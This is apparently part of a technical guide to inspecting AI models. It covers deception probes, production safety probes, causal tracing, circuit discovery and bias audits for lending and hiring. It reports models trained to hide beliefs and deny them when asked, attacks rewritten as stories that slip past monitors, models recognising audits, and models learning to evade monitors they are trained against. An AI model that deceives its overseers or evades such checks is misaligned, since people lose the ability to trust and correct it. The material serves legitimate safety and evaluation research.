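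They then tested this probe, a newer one and a monitor based on output probabilities in a different situation, using 13 versions of two Qwen models that they had trained to hide something. For example, one version assumed that every user was female. It wrote this in its reasoning and chose feminine word endings when translating into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

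Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. On the original Qwen models, which had only been told to lie, these monitors typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the 2025 probe scored 0.52, the output monitor 0.50 and the newer probe 0.65. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model treats as true.

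A change of writing style can make a probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model family. The probes ranked deceptive answers almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.998, when the test data resembled the training data. When the largest model wrote in other styles, such as slang or mock Shakespeare, its probe did no better than chance. Training the probe on four styles raised its average score to 0.98 on four other styles not used in training.

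Varied styles did not solve the whole problem, because the probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. A probe trained on the largest model's false answers to factual questions scored 0.147 on cases where the model's statements contradicted its estimated beliefs. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The study is a single-author preprint and covers only deception induced by instructions.

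### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have gone furthest in using probes on live systems. Their probes screen for dangerous requests or content rather than factual mistakes, but these deployments show how much computation a monitor needs and how it performs at scale.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind Google DeepMind's monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks. Simple probes failed on very long prompts. One that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden among hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code, because the harmless code lowered the average. The improved probe averages the score over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

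The researchers chose the threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. All the test sets differed from the training data in some way, and the probe had not been trained on very long prompts. The comparison below is with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model asked to judge the same prompts. A jailbreak is wording designed to get round a model's safeguards.

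| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

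The probe had an overall weighted error of 2.64 per cent, against 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Referring the most uncertain 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either achieved alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe did worst on attacks rewritten to avoid detection, the condition most relevant to defence and fraud.

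Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's system for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes and sends suspicious ones to a second language model. The final decision combines both scores. In December 2025, Anthropic tried the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on the results. The probe referred about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second model, and the system marked 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal. It used 3.5 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic's previous safeguard needed.

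The 0.05 per cent figure includes any exchanges that the system was right to refuse, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also does not measure how many dangerous exchanges the system missed. Some evidence on misses comes from testers hired to attack the system, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. No single method drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Live traffic and human attackers both differ from the mostly synthetic training data, so they are a stronger test than a held-out part of the same dataset.

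These results do not carry over directly to unreliable outputs. A request for help with a weapon has a recognisable subject, but a wrong set of target coordinates may look like a correct one. Developers can write thousands of examples of dangerous requests, but they can collect a model's real mistakes only by checking its answers.

### Limits of probes

A probe finds activations that correlate with a label, but those activations may not cause the failure. In Kumar's experiment, Gemma answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of the cases where it was told to lie. The probe scored these correct answers as highly as the lies, so it may have detected the instruction rather than the deception. *Detection Without Correction* tested causation by steering seven models along the direction that a probe had linked to invented answers, but this did not make any of them produce factual answers. A correlation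 can still be useful for raising alarms, but it may disappear when conditions change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the need for carefully chosen training data.

A probe's training data largely determines what it detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some probes that their developers present as deception probes have in effect learned to detect lies, whether or not there is an intention to deceive.

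An accurate model produces few failures to label. A recogniser that fails once in 1,000 uses yields about ten failures for every 10,000 outputs checked. In the 2024 study, Prophecy did little better than chance on the photographs (0.06) because the network had made few mistakes on its training data. After the researchers balanced the right and wrong answers, the score rose to 0.50. Developers can also create failures artificially, but these may produce different activations from natural ones.

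The same scarcity limits what a monitor can add to a reliability claim. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures in time for someone to correct them, one use in 10,000 ends in an uncorrected failure. A tester needs 29 independent failures, all of them caught, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than a tenth of failures. Collecting 29 natural failures would take about 29,000 checked outputs, almost as many as the 29,956 failure-free trials that would show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, without separate evidence about the monitor.

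Updating a model can make a probe inaccurate, because the probe is fitted to the old version's activations and retraining changes what those activations represent. Anthropic's researchers first developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the version in the shadow deployment used activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it was monitoring. An organisation that adopts each new model within 30 days would have to refit the probe, reset its threshold and test it again each time. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less effective, because the model may learn to continue the unwanted behaviour in a form the monitor does not detect.

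### Reading the model's written reasoning

A person or a second model can also check the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. This reasoning is text the model produces, not a record of its internal state, so it can be as incomplete as the explanations discussed earlier. But a reader can see from it why a case looks suspicious, whereas a probe gives only a number.

In the experiment by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, compared with 0.65 for the best probe. The comparison favoured the language model, however, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to confirm that these models held the hidden beliefs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the wider evidence on probes and text-based monitors as mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate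 language model tended to make different mistakes, and that combining them worked better than either alone. A target recogniser or credit scorer writes no reasoning, so its monitor has to use its inputs, output scores and activations.

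## Causal tracing of where a decision is made

Causal tracing tests whether particular activations cause a failure, whereas a probe can detect activations that only accompany it. Researchers replace some of the activations in one run of a model with those from another run and see whether the output changes. The method requires white-box access and a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, such as a misidentified vehicle or an odd preference between two shares.

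### Three runs of the same model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the method to find where a language model stores facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and software records all the activations.
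2. In the corrupted run, software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". This hides the subject of the sentence, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, software repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean activation at one layer and one token. The later layers then process this mixture as usual.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

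indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.70 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect is 0.60, so restoring the component recovers 0.60 / 0.80 = 75 per cent of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restored run for every layer and token produces a map of how much each restoration recovers. A 20-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 960 restored runs.

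Unlike Shapley values, these percentages do not add up to a fixed total. If information passes through three components in turn, restoring any one of them may recover most of the answer, so all three can score 75 per cent. The map is also imprecise about which layer matters, because researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because restoring a single layer's contribution has little effect.

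Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers read (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion adjustable values. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6, so the researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts.

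Causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. A medical researcher might use it to estimate how much of a drug's effect on strokes comes from lowering blood pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the mathematics in 2001, and Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020.

### From single components to circuits

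Researchers now often replace the noise with a second real prompt, a method known as activation patching. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of copying one component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. An evaluator could do the same with a radar recogniser, using two images of one vehicle on different ground to find which layers carry the effect of the ground.

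Patching one component at a time doesn't show how the components work together. Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, a set of components and connections that can produce the behaviour by itself. Software scores every connection, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and replaces the activations elsewhere with those from another prompt. If the output barely changes, the circuit is a candidate explanation of the behaviour.

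The cost depends on how software obtains the scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of these methods, compare several:

| Method | Output | Model runs for each pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | The measured effect of each connection | One for each connection |
| Attribution patching | An estimate of each effect, from gradients | A small fixed number |
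| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | A better estimate, from several steps | A small multiple of the number of steps, typically five |

Exact patching would need about 30,000 runs for a model with 30,000 connections. Mueller and colleagues found exact patching too slow on their larger models. Gradients can be used to estimate its results, but the estimates can be wrong, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction.

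Attribution graphs give more detail. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are features that a person may be able to interpret, and its arrows show the estimated contribution of each feature to later ones. The features come from a substitute network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks, which researchers must first train for each model. The graph describes the original model only as far as the imitation is accurate, so researchers check it by intervening on the original.

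### Why a model prefers the first company it reads

*Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) combines a large output test with a partial test of cause. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba, chose the better of two investments. The options were 18 large American technology and media companies, presented in every possible pair and in both orders. With ten criteria (such as growth or risk), two wordings, four styles of adviser and three repeats, this design gives 73,440 observations.

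The measure was the probability that the model chose a company when the question named it first, minus the probability when the question named it second. The table gives the typical difference, in percentage points, for five of the criteria. A positive value means the model favoured the company named first.

| Criterion | 1.5 billion values | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 |
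| Sentiment | 82.7 | 35.2 | −2.1 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Innovation | 64.9 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Risk | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 |

A shift of 82.7 points means a company with a 90 per cent chance of being chosen when named first has about a 7 per cent chance when named second. The largest model did much better, but not reliably. When the researchers told it to act as a conservative adviser, its shift on growth rose from zero to 48.8 points in favour of the second company. Rewording the question reduced its shift on risk from 28.1 to 6.3 points.

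Dimino and colleagues then looked for the source of the preference inside the models by converting the residual stream at each layer into scores for the two companies, as if that layer were the last. The early layers showed almost no preference. It was concentrated in layers 12 to 24 of the two smaller models and layers 32 to 48 of the largest. The preference becomes visible in these layers, but earlier layers may have contributed to it. The study is also inconsistent about the 7-billion-parameter model, because its estimates favour the first company on every criterion while its discussion of the internal scores describes a slight preference for the second.

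To test for causation, the researchers set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measured how much the gap between the two companies' scores changed. They name five heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and 13 in the largest as consistent sources of the bias. Nearly all the heads named in the two smaller models are in layers 16 to 23, and those in the largest are in layers 25 to 36.

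Only 40 to 46 per cent of the strongest heads were the same for both wordings. That overlap is far more than chance would produce, but it hardly supports the researchers' conclusion that wording doesn't change which heads carry the bias. They also don't report whether switching off all the named heads together eliminates the order effect.

Activation patching would be a stricter test, but the paper leaves it to future work. An evaluator could run the model with the two companies in reverse order, then copy one attention head's output from that run into the original run. Both runs contain the same companies, so anything the model has learned about them stays constant. If copying the output reverses the model's choice, that head carries an effect of the order.

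Other studies have connected such preferences to a model's internals. Li and Gao, in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the modules behind GPT-2's habit of choosing option "A" in multiple-choice questions. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, shifted five models' general lean towards buying or selling by changing a single neuron (one unit in a feed-forward block) in each. The neuron is in the middle-to-late layers, which is similar to Dimino's result, but they caution that this similarity does not show a shared mechanism.

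### The place that tracing finds may not be the best place to repair

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to how easily editing that layer would change a fact. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to alter it. The paper tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion adjustable values, using Meng's editing method, which rewrites part of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated.

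The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. One reason for the small gain may be that average editing scores were above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that closely matched the conditions of tracing. In that task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

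Given these results, a bank cannot assume that altering the heads named by Dimino and colleagues is the best way to remove the order effect, although tracing may still be an accurate account of how information flows through the network. As a broader alternative, Wang et al., in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed how attention works between all the documents in a prompt, so that their order no longer affects the result. They report gains of 8 to 10 percentage points when models judge pairs of answers.

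Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for Hase's result. Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a component's activations to try to isolate a single piece of information, but this can switch on a pathway that the model was not using.

For example, suppose a component has two activations, and later layers use only the second. On prompt A the activations are (2, 0), and on prompt B they are (0, 0). The component therefore does nothing to distinguish the prompts, and copying its whole activation from A to B would not change the output. Now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

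patched B = B + (v·A − v·B) v = (0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The second activation, which was 0 on both prompts, is now 1, and the output changes. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to tell A from B. An edit to the weights can likewise change the output by creating a pathway where the fact was never stored. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that passed further checks on its role, so not every such result is affected. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to this problem than patches inside feed-forward blocks.

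### The result depends on the comparison

The amount of noise can determine whether there is any effect to trace. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites a finding that the model can still produce the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Meng and colleagues reported that their results were robust to different noise settings, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated their calculation and found the pattern less stable.

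Replacing the noise with a second prompt avoids artificial activations, but it reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, patching between a prompt asking which country Angela Merkel leads and one asking the same about Joe Biden can find components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss those that establish that the answer should be a country. Patching between two radar images that differ only in the ground would likewise miss components that respond only to the vehicle's shape. A more basic problem is that an investigator must already know what a planted trigger is to trace it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses the three runs to trace a phrase that makes a model switch from English to French, and the corrupted run replaces that phrase with noise.

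Setting activations to zero can mislead too, by making neurons appear to hold an answer when they don't. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all these questions, with no sign of information about any particular city.

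Some heads in the Qwen2.5 study may be of this kind, because zeroing was the study's only causal test. Yavuz's work is a single-author preprint, but its control takes little extra work. An evaluator who has zeroed a component can also replace its activation with values from other ordinary inputs.

### Several circuits can explain the same behaviour

An explanation is less useful to an investigator if another fits equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several incompatible interpretations. Two investigators could therefore apply the same standards to the same network and reach different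 conclusions.

Yavuz found similar ambiguity in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion adjustable values. The questions required two steps, such as identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* and then going from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) to the final one. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

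Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. Sometimes one neuron was enough, while one case needed eight. This ambiguity was most common when the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data. The neurons had similar effects when he rephrased a question, but much weaker effects on different questions.

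The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues measures how closely a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour. Its score averages the gap between circuit and model over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is perfect. For Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model tested, the method that did best overall (attribution patching with integrated gradients) had these scores:

| Task | Random circuit | Best overall method |
|---|---|---|
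| Choosing the right name to complete a sentence | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Easier school science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Harder school science questions | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The circuits match the model almost perfectly on simple, repetitive tasks and less well on science questions, which are still much simpler than a credit report or a target list. A close match doesn't prove the circuit is the right one, so Mueller and colleagues trained a model whose circuit they already knew. The best method scored 0.81 at picking out the true connections, on the same ranking measure used for the credit models. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report that researchers improved on the benchmark's original methods by combining several of them and discarding components whose effects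 were unstable.

There is less evidence on larger models. Yavuz describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire on Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion adjustable values. Goodfire used an attribution graph to select 18 neurons related to *The Lion King*. Removing them lowered the probability of the right answer, "Scar", to 0.24, and the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons left the probability at 0.91. This shows that the selected group affects the answer, but Goodfire does not say in its public account whether removing fewer neurons, or different ones, would have had the same effect.

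### Explaining a failure and predicting others

Tracing can support an explanation of a known failure if the explanation passes several checks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) lists five useful ones: whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, is necessary for it, outperforms random connections, is found again in other samples, and works on related tasks. Investigators also need the exact version of the model and the original input. If a targeting error came from an outdated map, tracing could show that the model used the map, but not that the map was wrong.

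Most validation so far has used cases that the model answered correctly. Hase and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and Yavuz kept only questions that the models answered correctly. Mueller and colleagues also excluded wrong answers when they tested methods for locating concepts inside a model. Someone investigating a mistaken strike or a bad loan would be tracing a wrong answer, which a model may produce through less regular processes than those behind its correct answers.

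An explanation is more valuable if it predicts new failures. If certain heads make Qwen2.5 favour the company named first, the same model may also favour the first of two loan offers or the first of two proposed targets. An evaluator can test this by asking each question with the options in both orders. Yavuz's results on new questions were weak, so the prediction may not hold.

Tracing cannot show how often a model fails, because its percentages measure how much a component affects chosen outputs. A component might recover 75 per cent of the effect in each of ten failures, whether those ten came from a hundred uses or a million. To estimate the failure rate, an evaluator must count failures in a sample of uses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports such a count for order effects, made without looking inside the models. When one investment was clearly better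 than the other, position determined none of 1,260 choices, which puts the failure rate for such choices below about 0.3 per cent. Position had more influence when the options were close.

Tracing can still help an evaluator decide which uses to sample separately. If it suggests that an order effect will be strong in comparisons of risk, the evaluator can test the model's outputs on a separate sample of those questions to measure the failure rate, as with the desert and snow images. A small general test might include too few questions about risk to reveal the problem.

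## Inspecting a model for bias

Bias is a systematic lean in a model's decisions that the relevant evidence does not justify. The decisions may lean against a group of people, for example if a lender's model refuses applicants it would have approved under another name. This harms those people and may break the law. The decisions may also lean towards a kind of choice, such as buying shares or choosing whichever company the question names first. A lean towards buying can lose an investor's money without treating anybody unfairly. Evaluators can look for both kinds of bias by changing a detail that should not affect the decision and checking whether it does.

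### Paired tests

In a paired test, the evaluator gives the model two versions of a case that differ in a single trait. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran this test on Google's Gemma-3-12B with 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. Both researchers work at the Bank of England, but their paper is a preliminary draft and does not represent the Bank's views.

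Only pairs with two different outcomes provide information about the effect of the name. If the model approves b pairs only under the White name and c pairs only under the Black name, out of n pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / n

Here b was 12 and c was 10, so the name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, or 1.5 per cent. These changes almost cancelled out, leaving a gap of 2/1,500, or 0.13 percentage points. If names had no consistent effect, each of the 22 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 12 to 10 would not be unusual. The standard error is about √22 / 1,500, or 0.3 points, so the result is also consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.75 points.

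In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) used data from real loan applications and found that several generations of language models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical White applicants. The differences were larger for riskier loans. According to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, telling the models to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the average gap in interest rates by 60 per cent.

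*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five models by asking them to set mortgage rates for applicants whose race was stated directly. The racial gaps in those rates were generally smaller and less frequent when the prompt included more financial details. With the shorter prompt, three models had an average gap at least as large as the 13.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that an earlier study had found before adjusting for differences between borrowers.

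A much larger experiment found no reliable gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. They had chosen their main test before collecting any data. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, 36 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level would have an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one false finding. They also planted disparities of known sizes, and their measurements rose and fell with them, so the test could detect a gap.

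The choice of names can also create a false finding. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the one apparent pattern in four open models seemed to come from a single name. The researchers recommend using several names for each group and measuring how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

### What paired tests miss

A paired test measures the effect of one trait in one kind of prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much a more realistic prompt can change the result. They gave models real CVs with altered names, asked whether each applicant should get an interview, and tested four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the instructions appeared to work, and the gaps in four open models were below about 2 percentage points.

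The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 for individual combinations of model, instruction and context. All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

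Asking the models to write out their reasoning first removed the measurable racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10 per cent of candidates. A bank that tested a lending model with a short prompt and then added its own credit policy would therefore need to test the model again. Similarly, the instruction that worked in Bowen's experiment may not work with other prompts.

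Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's race or sex, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. In one example, the model accepted a candidate for having strong technical experience but rejected an otherwise identical candidate with a different name, partly for having a military background.

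Removing names doesn't solve the problem either, because other details can indicate the same trait. When the researchers linked anonymous CVs to either a historically Black college or a mostly White one, several models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges may differ in prestige as well as in the race of their students, so race may not explain the whole gap. A conventional credit scorer often receives no name but may receive a postcode that carries some of the same information.

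Models can also recognise these tests, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that they almost always did so when an audit's purpose was obvious. When two candidates with identical qualifications were compared side by side, the models rated them equally, whether the candidates differed in race or in a hobby. A tie in such a test may therefore reflect the obvious match between the candidates, and it shows little about how the model ranks real applicants, who are never identical.

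Finally, a model that treats identical files equally can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose a credit model ignores race but relies on length of credit history, which predicts repayment well for one group and poorly for another. It will pass every paired test but make more mistakes about the second group. To detect this difference, the lender has to compare forecasts with repayments separately for each group.

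### From reading a trait to testing its effect

The first step in inspecting the model's internals is to train a probe, as described earlier, to predict the trait from the model's activations. If the probe can identify which applications have Black names, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it in the decision.

A probe's accuracy at predicting race from a model's activations does not show whether the model is biased. Suppose the first of two activations reflects an applicant's income and the second reflects the race suggested by the applicant's name. If the model's approval score equals the first activation, a probe can predict race perfectly from the second, but changing the second has no effect on the score. If the score were instead the first activation minus a fifth of the second, the same probe would be just as accurate, but the model would be biased.

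To tell these cases apart, the evaluator removes the trait and runs the model again. If v is the direction in the activations that represents the trait, scaled to a length of 1, and h is the list of activations, the edit is

h' = h − (h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far the activations extend along v. For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The edited activations are (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which no longer extend along v.

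If the decisions stay the same, the model probably wasn't using that direction. If they change, the edit may have removed a bias, or it may have damaged something else the model uses. The evaluator can check for damage by removing a random direction for comparison and by testing the model on unrelated tasks. Training a new probe on the edited activations can also help show whether other directions still carry the trait.

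### Removing race and sex from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks used a gentler version of this edit on four open models. They calculated the average activations for each group in a separate set of invented cases, and took the difference between the averages as the direction for race or sex. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint between the two groups:

h' = h − (h·v − b)v

Here b is the midpoint's position along v. If one group averages 2 along v and the other averages 1, b is 1.5, and the activations in the earlier example become (1.7, 0.6). The researchers made this change at every layer and every token. Removing the direction completely had worked for two of the models in early trials, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers.

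The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when only the college indicated the candidate's race, although the researchers had found the directions from invented cases that stated race or suggested it by name. It had some side effects, shown here as percentages:

| Model | General-knowledge score, before and after | Candidates accepted with realistic prompt, before and after |
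|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9, 79.8 | 39.7, 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7, 75.2 | 79.6, 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3, 76.2 | 83.1, 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2, 69.5 | 53.5, 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Suppose an edit only closes the gap between two groups of equal size, and both end up at a rate between their original rates. The overall rate can then change by at most half the gap. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, which would allow a change of at most 6 points. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made the model more lenient in general. A lender that made such an edit would have to recheck its default forecasts as well as its treatment of different groups.

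### A racial signal behind equal mortgage decisions

In the mortgage study, Gemma-3-12B approved almost equal shares of applications with Black and White names, but its activations still differed between the two groups. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activations for each White-name application from those for its Black-name pair and averaged the results. The length of this average difference rose from nearly zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its largest, it was only about 1 per cent of the size of the activations.

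To find out whether this signal could affect decisions, they used steering, which here means adding a multiple of the average difference d to the activations:

h' = h + αd

When α is 1, the addition equals the average effect of changing a White name to a Black one. The researchers took 32 applications with White names that the model had approved and tried values of α up to 40. At the highest value, steering in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Steering in the opposite direction, on applications with Black names that the model had refused, produced far fewer approvals.

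This shows that the model's decisions can respond to the racial signal, but only when the signal is many times stronger than a name normally makes it. The paired test found no consistent effect at normal strength. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names of the same race, and far fewer decisions changed. But those differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same α would have disturbed the model less. A random direction of the same length as the racial one would have been a stricter control.

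The results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering had the most effect on applications with Black names, and in Llama-3.1-8B it made the output incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions. The hidden signal still matters in practice. The researchers found that Gemma could be made to treat the two groups differently by rewording its instructions, without openly asking for racial bias, or by a very small amount of retraining. A bank that rewrites its prompt or retrains the model therefore cannot rely on an earlier paired test.

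### Sparse autoencoders

An evaluator has to choose a trait before removing its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to reveal which concepts are active without that choice. A language model represents far more concepts than it has activations in one layer, so each activation contributes to many concepts and has no clear meaning on its own. The autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one input.

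Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, set out the calculation. The first half of the autoencoder turns the activations h into features f, and the second half rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(Ah + b)

ĥ = Df

ReLU is the function described earlier that turns negative totals into zero. A and D are grids of weights, b is a list of constants, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Training minimises

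‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ makes the list of active features shorter and easier to read, but loses more of the original information. Once the autoencoder is trained, another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. In one example, a question about the capital of France activates features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine. To steer the model, an evaluator raises or lowers the value of one feature and passes the rebuilt activations to the next layer.

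Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays but write in their own names, apply these methods to the open models GPT-2 and Gemma. Their demonstrations include credit risk, trading, sentiment, bias and invented answers. They argue that a bank could use readable features to explain a model to its regulator, and could suppress unwanted features without retraining. To do this, the bank would also have to show that the features are labelled correctly and that the list of them is reasonably complete.

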